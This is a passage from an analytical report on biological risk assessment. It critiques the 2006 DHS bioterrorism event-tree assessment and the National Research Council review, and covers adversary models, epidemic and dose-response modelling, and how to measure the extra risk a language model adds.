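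The experts gave a range for each probability as well as a single estimate. For each agent, a computer then drew 500 complete sets of probabilities from these ranges, with a sampling technique that nuclear safety analysts had used before. It calculated the tree once for each set and combined each result with estimates of the number of deaths. The analysts merged the results for the 28 agents using the experts' estimates of how likely a terrorist was to choose each one.

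According to the department, a typical scenario might have a probability of about one in ten billion, given the use of a particular agent, and might kill tens of thousands of people or more. At that probability, a scenario with 10,000 deaths adds one-millionth of an expected death to the estimate for that agent. The estimate is therefore the sum of a very large number of tiny contributions, and nobody can check any of them against experience.

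The main product was a ranking of the 28 agents, with a chart showing the average risk and a low and a high estimate for each. The analysts first divided every figure by the total average risk from all the agents, so that the averages added up to 1. Readers could compare the agents' shares of the risk, but couldn't tell how many deaths each share represented.

### What the National Research Council objected to

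The department had asked the National Research Council, then the research arm of the National Academies, to review the method. The council's *Interim Report on Methodological Improvements* (2007) found the work mostly consistent with accepted practice in fields such as reactor and chemical safety, but warned that event trees were not developed to model intelligent adversaries. The final report, published in 2008, was much harsher and advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected its deficiencies.

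The main objection was that the assessment treated attackers' choices as chance events. Unlike a generator that breaks down, a terrorist may well look for the weakest defence. Suppose an attacker can choose between A, which would cause 100 units of harm, and B, which would cause 90. Experts think there is an 80 percent chance that he will choose A, so the expected harm is 98. The government then introduces a defence that reduces the harm from A to 10. If the probabilities stay the same, the defence appears to reduce the expected harm to 26 (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 90), but an attacker who has noticed it will switch to B and cause 90.

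The 2006 assessment had this weakness throughout. The committee pointed out that if scientists completely revised their estimate of how much harm an agent could do, the assessment's probability that terrorists would choose it would stay the same. It concluded that for a problem this complex, the probability that an attacker makes a given choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input".

*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), a commentary by five committee members, illustrates the objection by imagining the method in use before September 11, 2001. They argued that experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center as a target and aircraft as a weapon, and that multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk seem insignificant. The example is less decisive than it looks,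 because any one path in a finely divided tree has a small probability, including the path that events eventually follow, and a proper PRA adds up all the paths. Their stronger point is that al-Qaeda chose its plan deliberately, so an analyst who spreads the probability over many inferior plans will underestimate the probability of the plan that best serves the attacker's aims.

The committee also thought the assessment and the models of how disease would spread were far too complicated for the evidence behind them. It saw no need for the experts to give a range for every probability. If a branch's probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the overall chance of taking that branch is 0.2. An analyst who starts with 0.2 gets the same average result with much less work. The committee recommended removing two of the 17 stages and combining others.

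Part of the complexity concealed a mistake. One stage allowed for repeated attacks, each with the same chance, λ, of escaping the authorities. The expected number of attacks, counting the first, is then

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}$$

If λ is 0.9, the correct answer is 10. The department's report instead gave a formula that produces 1.25, and a later correction produced 91. The committee added that even the right formula would be unrealistic, because everyone would behave differently after the first attack.

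It also criticised the ranking for showing only each agent's share of the total risk, which hides changes in the total. Suppose three agents have risks of 60, 30 and 10 expected deaths, or shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If better detection and treatment reduce all three risks by two-thirds, the shares stay the same, so a government that used the ranking to judge its biodefence programme could not tell that it had worked. An AI assessment in this form would also miss an increase in risk if a model tripled the risk from every agent.

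Dividing by the total also prevented outsiders from reproducing the results. The committee found that the experts had given three of the 28 agents a combined 80 percent chance of selection. Readers needed this figure to judge how much the ranking depended on a few opinions about terrorists' preferences, but they could not work it out from the executive summary.

### Homeland Security's reply

In a detailed response to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) agreed that the modelling of adversaries needed improvement and said it had already adopted several of the committee's suggestions, but it rejected the advice to stop using the assessment. It also questioned why the committee had changed its mind. The committee said it had not received the full assessment in time for its interim report. DHS said its security records showed that copies went to the chair and one other member in October 2006, months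 before the interim report was published.

The department answered the main objection by arguing that its probabilities did take account of terrorists being intelligent. Analysts from the intelligence agencies had discussed terrorists' aims and how they make decisions before giving their estimates, and the analysts had real, if incomplete, information about what these groups do. According to DHS, one committee member, Stephen Pollock, defended this view at a meeting in February 2007. The argument is reasonable, because an analyst who says there is an 80 percent chance that a group will choose option A may have thought hard about why the group would want to.

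The department then commissioned a technical note from two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt. They accepted that the probability of an attack is by far the hardest part of the calculation, but argued that comparing probabilities is easier than estimating their absolute values. Many people would agree, for example, that a radiological attack is more likely than one with a nuclear device, even if they could not give a probability for either. Ezell and von Winterfeldt recommended estimating all the probabilities for a baseline of current defences and terrorist capabilities, and re-estimating them whenever the defences change. They saw no fundamental difference between these estimates and the conditional probabilities in a study of natural hazards or machinery. Ezell and colleagues defended the same position in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2010.

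The two men also polled seven prominent risk experts, including John Garrick, who had helped to devise the risk triplet, and Elisabeth Paté-Cornell. Five agreed that PRA and event trees are useful for terrorism. The other two had reservations about relying on them exclusively and wanted to add other methods while keeping probabilities. The poll covered a narrower question than the one in dispute, because the experts commented only on the general approach and were not necessarily familiar with the 2006 assessment. The committee's final report was close to the experts' position, recommending other models "in addition to using event trees".

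The advice to estimate the probabilities again after each change is sound, and it would have corrected the problem in the example with options A and B. But it was very difficult to follow in the 2006 assessment, which had thousands of probabilities for each agent. The interim report noted that any change of assumptions had to go through an analyst and caused a significant delay. An official cannot easily compare twenty possible defences if the method needs a new round of expert interviews to give a correct result for each one.

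The department was more convincing about the mathematics. It could find only three alleged errors in the draft and accepted just one, the formula for repeated attacks. It said this error had no effect on the published results, because it cancelled out when the analysts divided by the total, and that it would have changed absolute results by a factor of two, not ten. The committee had chosen 0.9 only as an illustration, and with a value of 0.6 the faulty formula gives about half the right answer, so the committee probably exaggerated the damage. But presenting results as shares of a total would also make such an error harder for a reviewer to notice.

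The department replied that its customers had asked for the ranking. The White House official who used the assessment told the committee that he was satisfied with relative priorities, and restoring the absolute values would take the "push of a button". Relative values may well be enough to decide which of two vaccines to develop first, but they are not enough to decide how much to spend on vaccines in total or whether to release an AI model.

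DHS and the committee also disagreed about how to handle uncertainty. DHS said that if it had used only averages, leaders would have treated the ranking from 1 to 28 as firm, even though the overlapping ranges showed it was not. The committee was right that the ranges do not affect the average, but officials still need to see them, as DHS argued. Using ranges for the few probabilities that matter most and single values for the rest could have satisfied both.

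Finally, the department complained that the committee had barely mentioned its simpler scoring method for ranking the agents, which had confirmed 75 to 80 percent of the PRA's priorities. This agreement is reassuring only to the extent that the two methods used different evidence. It also leaves unclear what the PRA's millions of paths had added. Parnell and colleagues wrote that none of the changes in the department's next assessment, completed in 2008, would have altered the committee's findings.

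### Models in which the attacker chooses

The committee proposed several ways to represent an attacker who has aims and reacts to defences. The cheapest is a red team, a group of people who play the attackers and try to win. According to the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, another chapter of the review, red teams are good at revealing what officials have overlooked. They don't produce a probability or indicate how to divide money between defences.

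A decision tree requires the smallest change to the 2006 method. It keeps chance events, such as whether the authorities detect a plot, but the analyst assumes the attacker always chooses the option with the greatest expected harm. In the earlier example, the attacker chooses A before the government acts and B afterwards, so the harm falls from 100 to 90. The analyst no longer has to ask experts how likely the attacker is to choose A.

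A defender-attacker-defender model adds the government's own choices. The government chooses a defence *d*, the attacker sees it and chooses an attack *a*, and the government responds with whatever emergency measures *m* its earlier choice made possible:

$$\min_{d}\ \max_{a}\ \min_{m}\ \left(\text{damage}_{d,a} - \text{mitigation}_{d,a,m}\right)$$

This can reverse the conclusion drawn from an event tree. Suppose that, leaving aside the emergency measures, the government could spend the same money either on a narrow defence that reduces A's harm to 10, as before, or on a broad one that halves the harm from both options, to 50 and 45. With fixed probabilities, the narrow defence is better, since it leaves an expected harm of 26 rather than 49. If the attacker reacts, the broad defence is better, since it leaves a harm of 50 rather than 90.

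The committee's third proposal used game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what other people decide. An analyst generates many versions of a game with different plausible values for harm and cost, solves each one, and counts how often a given defence is the best choice. This method avoids overlooking a threat that ranks a close second on average. In 2008 nobody knew how long the calculations would take for a realistically sized problem.

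The three models don't require an estimate of how likely an attacker is to make a particular choice, but they do require other assumptions, including what the attacker wants. The committee cited evidence that al-Qaeda aimed to cause as much damage as possible and acknowledged that other groups might have different priorities. It argued that assuming attackers want to maximize damage errs on the safe side, because an attacker with another goal will do less harm than the model predicts.

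DHS's more serious criticism was that these models assume attackers know which choices will cause the most harm. It thought this unrealistic because even the US government, after a decade of sophisticated modelling, couldn't always predict the consequences of an attack. An accurate model would need the consequences that terrorists *expect*, which intelligence agencies have even less chance of discovering. The committee maintained that its defender-attacker-defender model used the same data as the existing assessment, but this is true only if one accepts that attackers are well informed.

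In the example, the disagreement depends on one number, the chance that the attacker notices the narrow defence. Suppose he prefers A. He does 10 units of harm if he doesn't notice the defence, and 90 if he notices it and switches to B. With the broad defence, he does 50 in either case, because A is still his best option. The narrow defence is therefore better only if the chance that he notices it is below 50 percent. Officials can compare the two defences this way without estimating 5,448 probabilities, and they can at least argue sensibly about whether this one is above or below 50 percent.

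AI complicates the department's argument, which depended on how much terrorist groups could find out and understand in 2008. A general-purpose model that explains technical literature might leave a group better informed about its options, which would make the committee's assumption more realistic. It might also give the group misplaced confidence in a poor plan. An assessor who treats attackers' knowledge as fixed will miss both possibilities.

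Both sides had some stake in the dispute. DHS noted that the committee's chair, Gregory Parnell, had been promoting his own decision-tree model at conferences, and the department was defending a product it had paid for. The committee warned that each of its alternatives might be inadequate on its own. Ezell and von Winterfeldt made the fair point that the newer models, like PRA before them, would have to be shown to be valuable in published work and practical use.

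### Is the problem biology or intent?

The 2006 assessment applied a method used for reactor accidents to bioterrorism, which changed both the hazard, from nuclear to biological, and the cause, from accidents to deliberate acts. Deliberate acts involving nuclear hazards and accidents involving biological ones each include only one of these changes, so considering them helps show which change caused the trouble.

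| | Accident | Deliberate act |
|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear** | Reactor meltdown | Nuclear war or nuclear terrorism |
| **Biological** | Laboratory accident | Bioterrorism |

Analysts find it hard to estimate the probability of a nuclear attack, even though nuclear weapons involve well-understood physics and scarce materials that inspectors can measure. So biology can't be the only reason the likelihood of bioterrorism is hard to estimate. Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who has long written about nuclear risk, complained that hardly anyone had tried to estimate how often nuclear deterrence could be expected to fail, and proposed that several prestigious scientific bodies do so. His proposal eventually led Congress to require a study, according to a committee member's account published by Johns Hopkins APL, a research laboratory that works for the US government.

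This was the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). It examines the strengths and weaknesses of different methods and the assumptions behind US security strategy, whereas Rasmussen tried to calculate the frequency of an accident. Its chapter on how governments use risk assessment notes that nuclear threats have evolved along with the leadership, capabilities and objectives of US adversaries. A valve's failure rate last year is good evidence of its failure rate this year, but the past is a much weaker guide to what a hostile government or terrorist group will do, whatever weapon it has. The radiological and nuclear attacks that Ezell and von Winterfeldt could rank but not quantify are an example of this difficulty. The 2008 committee likewise thought that its models of intelligent adversaries would suit chemical and radioactive threats as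 well as biological ones.

Intent therefore explains the most serious failure of the 2006 assessment, but not all of it. Some stages of an attack depend on what people choose to do, and others on whether they succeed. Probabilities of success are closer to those in a reactor study, since researchers could in principle measure how often people with a given level of skill complete a harmless task of similar difficulty. These probabilities are harder to measure in biology than in engineering, because so much depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing the work. There are also no operating records like those Rasmussen's team had for pumps and valves.

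This distinction is useful for AI because a model could affect both kinds of probability. It might help people succeed at a task, which most experiments try to measure, but it might also change how many people try or which option they prefer. Walsh's notional calculation, in which expected deaths rose from 500 to 1,700, compared the chances of success for an attack that someone had already decided to attempt. If a model also made the attempt twice as likely, the second figure would be 3,400, and tests of the model's biological knowledge would not detect this increase.

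### Laboratory accidents

Reactor methods have the best chance of working in biology for the fourth case in the table, a laboratory accident. A torn glove or a faulty air filter involves no adversary looking for the weakest defence, and accidents happen often enough to provide some data. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026 by the research organisation GovAI (Centre for the Governance of AI), describes laboratory accidents as frequent but usually less serious, and some forms of misuse as rarer but often more severe. It argues that assessments of AI and biology have concentrated on misuse and should pay more attention to accidents.

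GovAI recommends a central registry of incidents and near misses in work that combines AI and biology, building on existing schemes such as the US reporting system for select agents. The registry would provide something like Rasmussen's failure data. Near misses are useful in PRA because they show how often the first few branches of a path occur, even if the last safeguard has always held. A laboratory that recorded 40 minor equipment faults in a year, 2 of which also defeated a second barrier, could begin to estimate the probability of a release even if it had never had one.

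AI could increase the number of accidents without making any laboratory less careful. Suppose laboratories carry out 10,000 procedures a year and have one accident. AI tools then help experienced laboratories do another 10,000, which adds a second accident, and enable newcomers to do 2,000. The newcomers have five times the accident rate, so they add a third. The work has slightly more than doubled, while accidents have tripled. These numbers are hypothetical, but GovAI expects both more work by existing laboratories and more "gray zone" actors, such as hobbyists and poorly resourced laboratories, who mean no harm but lack biosafety training.

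Laboratory accidents are not perfectly random either. People cut corners when they are in a hurry, and a laboratory that fears punishment may not report its near misses. The gray zone actors who worry GovAI most are also the least likely to contribute to a registry. An analyst would therefore have good data on careful laboratories but little on careless ones, and would tend to underestimate the overall accident rate. Inspections or anonymous surveys could reduce this familiar kind of statistical bias, but no survey can establish how a terrorist would respond to a defence that does not yet exist.

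A reviewer should ask for separate estimates for accidents and attacks. A combined "biological risk" figure makes the attack estimate look more credible than it is, because the figure rests partly on accident data. It may also hide a change in the risk of attacks, because accidents are so much more common.

### How to recognise a misused event tree

A company or ministry may present its conclusions about an AI model as a chain of probabilities. The quickest way to check whether the calculation accounts for an attacker who adapts is to change a defence and see what else changes. For example, if the developer assumes that its model will refuse certain requests, the calculation should include the chance that the attacker turns to another company's model, or to one whose weights anyone can download. If the attacker in the calculation simply gives up, the assessors have treated him as a piece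 of equipment that fails, like a reactor's backup generator, rather than as a person who can try another route.

A reviewer can also count the probabilities in a tree and check the source of each. A tree with six branches, two of them based on experiments, may be more informative than one with thousands that a few colleagues estimated in meetings. The reviewer should examine especially closely the estimates of which agent, target or method an attacker would prefer, because these can determine the result. That may have happened when three agents received 80 percent of the selection probability. If the experts work for the developer or its contractor, a second group could independently estimate the most influential probabilities.

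Multiplying a long chain of probabilities can mislead when the same people have to succeed at every step. Suppose half of a group are skilled and have a 90 percent chance of completing each of five steps, while the other half have a 10 percent chance. The average for each step is 50 percent, and multiplying five of these averages gives about 3 percent. But about 30 percent of the group would finish, because nearly all the successes come from the skilled half, who tend to succeed at every step. This is the reactor engineers' common mode problem with correlated successes instead of correlated failures, and ignoring the correlation in this example makes the risk look about ten times smaller than it is.

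The units of a risk estimate also matter. An estimate of expected deaths, attacks per decade, or the ratio of the risk with the AI model to the risk without it may be wrong, but readers can dispute it. A score that gives each threat a share of a fixed total doesn't change when every threat grows by the same proportion, and a widely capable AI model might cause that kind of increase.

A reviewer should compare an assessment's summary with its calculation. The Rasmussen report's executive summary presented the results with more confidence than the data supported, even though the study had data from thousands of real components. If an assessor's plausible range for the likelihood of an AI-assisted attack runs from one in a thousand to one in ten million, and the assessor calls the likelihood "low" in the summary, the reviewer should ask which end of the range "low" describes.

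## Estimating consequences: doses, plumes and contagion

A risk assessment has to estimate how much harm an accident or attack would do as well as how likely it is. Engineers have a standard calculation for chemical and nuclear accidents, which starts with the amount of material that escapes and ends with the number of people it harms. The same calculation works for some biological hazards, but for an infection that passes from person to person it covers only the first cases. Epidemic models cover the rest, and they can produce very different estimates from almost identical inputs.

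### From a release to a number of casualties

*Overview of the MACCS Consequence Analysis Computer Code* (Nosek, 2020) describes a program that simulates the effects of a nuclear power plant accident on the surrounding area. The analyst specifies how much radioactive material escapes. A dispersion model calculates how the air carries and dilutes the drifting cloud, or plume. From the concentration at each place, the program calculates the dose people there receive, allowing for protective actions such as evacuation and decontamination. A dose-response curve then converts each dose into a chance of illness or death, and the sum of these chances is the expected number of casualties.

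Nobody knows what the weather will be on the day of a future accident, so the program repeats the calculation for a full range of weather conditions. This produces a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities, as the risk triplet requires.

The same chain works for chemicals. In *Modeling Acute Health Risks Associated with Accidental Releases of Toxic Gases*, Haskin, Ding and colleagues adapted the reactor program to accidents with hazardous chemicals. Their version can sample a year of hourly weather data (8,760 readings). Much of the physics of dispersion is the same for both hazards, and the main difference is how a dose affects the body.

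In both cases the amount released limits the total harm. Suppose a notional factory loses 1,000 units of a chemical, and less than 1 unit harms nobody. Then at most 1,000 people can come to harm:

$$\text{people harmed} \le \frac{\text{amount released}}{\text{smallest harmful dose}} = \frac{1{,}000}{1}$$

The real number would be far lower, because most of the chemical would never enter anyone's body. The number of casualties is also limited even if no dose is safe. If each unit of dose adds 1 percent to a person's chance of cancer, 1,000 units can cause at most 10 expected cancers, however many people share them. Radioactive material on the ground can expose several people at once and keep doing so for years, but it decays, so the total radiation it emits is also finite.

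Reviewers can use these limits to check any casualty figure quickly. The limits also bound the effect of errors. If an analyst overestimates the amount released by 10 percent, the upper limit rises by 10 percent. A steep dose-response curve can magnify the error in the casualty estimate, but the estimate still can't exceed the limit.

### Toxins and infections that do not spread

The chain applies to toxins with little change because a toxin does not multiply after release. It also applies to infections that generally do not pass between people, which the National Academies treat as a separate kind of biological threat. The organism multiplies inside each patient, but the number of patients cannot exceed the number of people exposed to the original material. Some of these organisms persist in the environment and cause problems long after release, so the analyst has to track exposure for longer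 than with a gas that disperses.

The 2006 bioterrorism assessment relied heavily on this kind of calculation. The Department of Homeland Security said that only 6 of the 28 agents were contagious enough for it to use an epidemic model. For the other 22, it combined dispersion models with a separate model of how far medical care would reduce illness and death. The department complained that its reviewers had hardly mentioned the dispersion models.

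For pathogens, the dose-response curve is the least reliable part of the estimate. Radiation researchers have unusually good human data because they have followed survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki for decades. But nobody can ethically give volunteers a dangerous infection to find out what dose kills them, so analysts work from animal experiments, laboratory accidents and outbreaks in which they can only guess the dose. They often fit a curve to data from animals that received high doses and extend it to people who would receive low ones.

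A common form of the curve assumes that each organism has the same small, independent chance *k* of starting an infection. For a dose of *d* organisms, the chance of infection is

$$P = 1 - e^{-kd}$$

If *k* is 0.001, a notional dose of 10 organisms infects about 1 percent of people. If *k* is 0.01, it infects about 10 percent. An analyst who doesn't know which value is right could misestimate casualties by a factor of ten. That is a serious weakness, but casualties still can't exceed the number of people exposed, and better measurements of *k* would narrow the range.

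### The reproduction number and the SEIR model

If patients infect other people, the amount originally released soon stops mattering, because each patient produces a new supply. The important quantity is the reproduction number, *R*, the average number of people one infected person infects. Epidemiologists write it as *R*₀ when everyone else is still susceptible. Britton and Pardoux (2018), in *Stochastic epidemics in a homogeneous community*, break it into three factors:

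$$R_0 = \text{contacts per day} \times \text{chance of infection per contact} \times \text{days infectious}$$

Suppose an infected person meets 10 people a day, has a 3 percent chance of infecting each of them, and is infectious for 5 days. Then *R*₀ is 10 × 0.03 × 5 = 1.5. The number of daily contacts depends on how people live, and the chance of infection and the infectious period depend on the patient and the treatment as well as the organism. *R*₀ is therefore not a fixed property of a pathogen, and a laboratory measurement alone could not determine it.

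To follow an epidemic over time, analysts commonly divide the population into four compartments: susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious, and recovered. The initials give the SEIR model its name. If *s*, *e*, *i* and *r* are the fractions of the population in each compartment, they change as follows:

$$s' = -\lambda s i, \qquad e' = \lambda s i - \nu e, \qquad i' = \nu e - \gamma i, \qquad r' = \gamma i$$

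Here λ is the daily number of contacts multiplied by the chance of infection, 1/ν is the average time before a person becomes infectious, and 1/γ is the average time they stay infectious. The first equation describes how people leave the susceptible group through contact with infectious people, and the others describe their movement through the remaining groups. In the example, λ is 0.3 and γ is 0.2, so λ/γ is again 1.5.

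The model is simple, but each refinement needs more data. In *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases*, Diekmann, Inaba and Thieme (2025) discuss versions in which people differ in household size, resistance to infection or willingness to wear masks. They add that real outbreaks give reason to let such traits change during an epidemic, which makes the mathematics much harder.

### How many people an epidemic infects

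For the basic model, one equation gives the fraction of the population, *z*, that a major epidemic eventually infects. By the end, each of the infected people has made *R* infectious contacts on average. If these contacts fall at random across the population, the average person receives *Rz* of them, and the chance of receiving none is *e*^(−*Rz*). The people who received none are the ones who escaped infection, so

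$$z = 1 - e^{-Rz}$$

This equation has no simple formula for *z*, but a computer can solve it by trying values. For *R* = 1.5, *z* is about 0.58. As a check, 1.5 × 0.58 is 0.87, and *e*^(−0.87) is about 0.42, so 42 percent escape infection and the other 58 percent are infected.

When *R* is below 1, the only solution is zero, because each group of patients infects a smaller group and the outbreak dies out. It still causes some cases. One case leads to *R* more on average, those lead to *R*² more, and the total is

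$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

With *R* = 0.9, this comes to 10 cases, including the first. The table applies both formulas to a hypothetical city of one million people, all of them susceptible.

| *R* | Chance that one introduction dies out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 10 cases on average |
| 1.1 | 91% | If it does not die out, about 176,000 cases (18%) |
| 1.5 | 67% | If it does not die out, about 583,000 cases (58%) |

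An analyst who estimates *R* at 0.9 when the true value is 1.1 has made an input error of about 20 percent. In a city of ten million, the estimate implies an outbreak of 10 cases, while the true value could lead to 1.76 million.

The infected fraction is most sensitive to *R* when *R* is close to 1. Raising *R* from 2 to 2.2 increases the fraction only from about 80 to 84 percent. A reviewer therefore needs to know whether the plausible range for *R* includes 1, because a single casualty figure is nearly meaningless if it does.

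The middle column comes from a formula in *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections*, which puts the chance that one introduction dies out at 1/*R*. An introduction can die out by luck because the first few patients may infect nobody. Under the same assumptions, the introductions that die out at *R* = 1.1 cause 11 cases on average, almost the same as at *R* = 0.9, so one small outbreak that died out is poor evidence that an organism cannot cause an epidemic. The formula also depends on how much the infectious period varies between patients. If everyone were infectious for exactly the same time, the chance of dying out at *R* = 1.5 would be 42 percent instead of 67 percent, so two diseases with the same *R* can carry different risks.

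*R* is hardest to estimate for new pathogens, when assessors need it most. According to Diekmann and colleagues, analysts can observe how fast cases of a new disease are growing, but to calculate *R* from that growth they also need to know the timing of transmission. If cases grow by 10 percent a day and each patient infects others after three days, *R* is about 1.3. If it takes six days, *R* is about 1.8. Analysts can't use this method for an organism that has never infected a population, including anything an AI system might design, because there are no cases to count.

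Analysts may only be able to give limits on an epidemic's spread. *Bounds on $R_0$ and final epidemic size when the next-generation matrix $M$* (2026) examines what can be concluded about $R_0$ and final epidemic size when we only partly know how much each group in a population infects the others. Wide limits are less satisfying than a single number, but they show decision-makers how much depends on the missing data.

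### The dispute over the government's disease model

In 2008 the National Research Council committee that reviewed the government's bioterrorism assessment concluded that the assessment's SEIR model required "data that do not exist". Scientists had only recently discovered some of the pathogens in nature, and many others had very few clinical or epidemiological records. The committee found that no pathogen on the list had enough data to support the model's level of detail. It recommended using the simplest model consistent with existing knowledge.

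It argued that detail can make a result worse. Experts cannot give sensible ranges for dozens of unmeasured quantities, or say how errors in one relate to errors in another, so the final range will be wrong too. Outsiders will also find it difficult to check a complicated model against a simpler one. A separate chapter by the National Academies committee warned that scientific knowledge might not be sufficient to validate the models at all.

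DHS replied that the committee had reviewed the wrong model. The detailed SEIR model, which the department had presented in February 2007, was a proposal for the 2008 assessment. The 2006 assessment had used SEIR only for its six contagious agents. The department had taken the inputs from more than 2,800 articles and had government health experts check them. It also traced key passages of the criticism to an email from Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard professor who was not on the committee. Lipsitch had heard only part of the presentation and wrote that he had "only an hour's exposure to the work".

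The department is right that a review of the 2006 assessment should have described the model that produced its results and credited Lipsitch. But the department planned to use SEIR for every agent in 2008, so the warning was relevant to its next assessment. The number of articles also does not show whether the necessary data existed, because thousands of papers on symptoms and treatment may contain very little about how often patients infect other people.

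The 2006 results also left out uncertainty about consequences. In a presentation quoted in the National Academies chapter, the department's contractor explained that the analysts omitted it "due to the overwhelming processing requirements". The ranking's high and low estimates therefore reflected uncertainty about the probabilities in the event tree, but not the full uncertainty about how many people each attack would harm. For a contagious agent with an *R* near 1, the omitted uncertainty could easily have been larger than the uncertainty that was included.

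A simpler model would also have lacked the missing data, but officials could have seen from it that the answer depended on one number, *R*. For values of *R* between 0.9 and 1.5, its estimates would have ranged from 10 cases to more than half the population. Officials could then have asked what it would take to measure *R* better or to push it below 1.

### Vaccines, behaviour and public response

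Governments and the public can change *R*, often by a large amount. In the earlier example, *R* was 1.5 with 10 contacts a day. If people cut their contacts to 6, it falls to 0.9 and the epidemic cannot sustain itself. A perfect vaccine given to 40 percent of people before the outbreak has the same effect, because 40 percent of infectious contacts reach someone who is immune. Britton and Pardoux give the general rule for the fraction *v* that has to be immune to prevent a major outbreak:

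$$v = 1 - \frac{1}{R_0}$$

For an *R*₀ of 1.5, one-third of the population must be immune to prevent a major epidemic. Vaccinating fewer people still helps. If 20 percent are immune, *R* falls to 1.2, and a major epidemic infects about 25 percent of the whole population instead of 58 percent. Without vaccination, an epidemic continues after a third of the population has caught the disease. Diekmann and colleagues explain that so many people are infected by then that they go on causing new cases, though fewer at each step.

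Protective actions also matter in a chemical or reactor accident, where people who evacuate avoid part of the dose from material that has already escaped. In an epidemic, people who stay at home also prevent infections in people they will never meet, so the same action has a greater effect the earlier it begins.

Walsh concludes that no one can determine the consequence of an attack from the pathogen and the method of delivery alone. Preparedness, human behaviour, policy and the weather also affect it, and the factors interact. A more severe disease would do more harm to each patient, but it might provoke a stronger public health response that reduces the number of patients. An assessor who changes only the severity may therefore be wrong even about whether total harm rises or falls.

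Good data on a disease do not remove this difficulty. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, several prominent modellers studied how a well-documented contagious disease would spread if it returned, and they disagreed considerably about which responses would be adequate. The committee, in a passage quoted by DHS, recalls that it took several years to find the main reasons. The modellers had made different assumptions about when patients become infectious relative to their symptoms and about how quickly health authorities would act. Biologists have no special ability to judge the speed of the authorities' response, because it depends on how institutions behave.

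Walsh avoided all these questions by using a placeholder of 100,000 deaths, which was reasonable for an exercise about the probability of success. But a company that multiplies a measured increase in that probability by a fixed death toll is assuming a particular country, level of immunity and government response. A reviewer should ask for those assumptions and for the result if the government responds two weeks later than assumed.

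### Harm besides deaths

The published results of the 2006 assessment included only deaths, although the department had also estimated illness and direct economic costs. The National Research Council committee agreed that deaths and illness should remain the main measures. It recommended adding direct and indirect economic losses, as well as damage to agriculture and the environment.

Counting only deaths can miss much of the harm from a biological attack or outbreak. In 1984, members of a religious group in Oregon deliberately contaminated food and made 751 people ill. Nobody died, so the attack would score zero on a scale of deaths. The contaminated letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States but had major economic and political effects. An outbreak confined to cattle could ruin farmers and close export markets without infecting anyone.

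Reactor analysts have long counted economic losses. MACCS estimates the cost of moving people, disposing of crops and milk, and cleaning up contaminated land. This part of the nuclear method transfers well to biological risk, because a closed farm or an empty city loses income for similar reasons whether the cause is radiation or disease. Indirect losses are harder to estimate, since frightened people may stop travelling even in places with no cases.

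DHS accepted the recommendation and reported that its 2008 assessment included indirect economic effects, agriculture and the environment. It objected to the committee's proposal to measure social and psychological harm in units that combine years of life lost with years lived in poor health. Using these units requires an estimate of how much an attack would damage people's mental health, and the department knew of no one who had produced one. The department was right that choosing a unit does not supply the missing data, but leaving the harm out treats it as zero, which is almost certainly wrong.

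Measuring all harm in a single unit, such as dollars, makes threats easier to compare, but it hides judgements about how many lost harvests equal a death. Reporting deaths, illness and financial losses separately lets agriculture and health ministries each see the harms that concern them. Political harm, such as lost trust in elections or in the food supply, may have to be described in words.

### Heavy tails in biology and nuclear war

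Consequences are heavy-tailed when rare, extreme outcomes account for much of the average. In the notional city with *R* = 1.1, for example, about 91 percent of introductions cause only a handful of cases, and the other 9 percent cause around 176,000 each. The average is about 16,000 cases, a result the model almost never produces, and more than 99 percent of that average comes from the major epidemics. An assessor who averaged a hundred outbreaks that all happened to be small would conclude that the danger was slight.

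The National Research Council committee wrote that a pandemic started by terrorists could cause millions of casualties, "far more than we would expect from nuclear terrorism" or chemical attacks. This compares the casualties a pandemic could cause with those expected from the other attacks, which makes the gap look larger. The nuclear comparison is also with terrorism, probably involving one weapon, rather than with nuclear war.

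Nuclear war also has a heavy tail. Physicists can calculate the blast and heat from one weapon fairly well, but the total harm depends on how many more weapons follow. Smoke from burning cities could also cool the climate and reduce harvests in countries that took no part, though scientists disagree about how severe this would be. Suppose, for illustration, that one nuclear explosion would kill 100,000 people and that there is a 1 percent chance of it escalating into a war that kills 100 million. The average is about 1.1 million deaths, and the unlikely war contributes 91 percent of it. If the chance of escalation is 10 percent, the average rises to about 10 million, and better blast calculations would not help determine which chance is right.

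A small change in one input can transform estimates for nuclear war as well as biological ones, so an assessor who dismisses biological estimates for this reason should be equally sceptical about nuclear estimates. The most extreme outcomes have different causes, however, because a nuclear explosion becomes a nuclear war when leaders decide to retaliate, while a contagious infection can become an epidemic even if nobody wants it to.

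Analysts can estimate the frequency of laboratory accidents much as they do for reactor accidents, but they can't always estimate the consequences the same way. A reactor contains a known amount of radioactive material, which limits the harm from the worst accident. The amount of a contagious organism kept in a laboratory doesn't limit the harm from its escape, so analysts need an epidemic model to estimate that harm.

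## Measuring what a language model adds to the risk

Even a good estimate of the total risk from biological attacks and accidents would not tell a company whether to release a language model, because most of that risk exists with or without it. The company needs to know how much the model adds:

$$\text{added risk} = R_{\text{with model}} - R_{\text{without model}}$$

Researchers usually estimate the added risk by measuring uplift, which means comparing people who have an AI system with people who have only other resources. They have made this comparison using written plans, computer-based problems and laboratory work, and the results differ widely.

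### Why the older methods give no ready answer

Event trees and epidemic models estimate total risk. In principle, an analyst could run them with and without a chatbot and subtract to find what the chatbot adds, as an engineer might do to find how much a second backup generator would improve a reactor's safety. This works for generators because engineers can test one by itself. A chatbot's contribution depends on who is using it, what that person already knows, and what they could have found out without it, so it can't be measured by testing the chatbot alone.

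Estimates of total risk are also far too uncertain for the difference between them to show how much a model adds. If experts put the annual risk somewhere between 100 and 10,000 expected deaths, and a new model then raised the true figure by half, a second panel of experts could easily give a lower total than the first.

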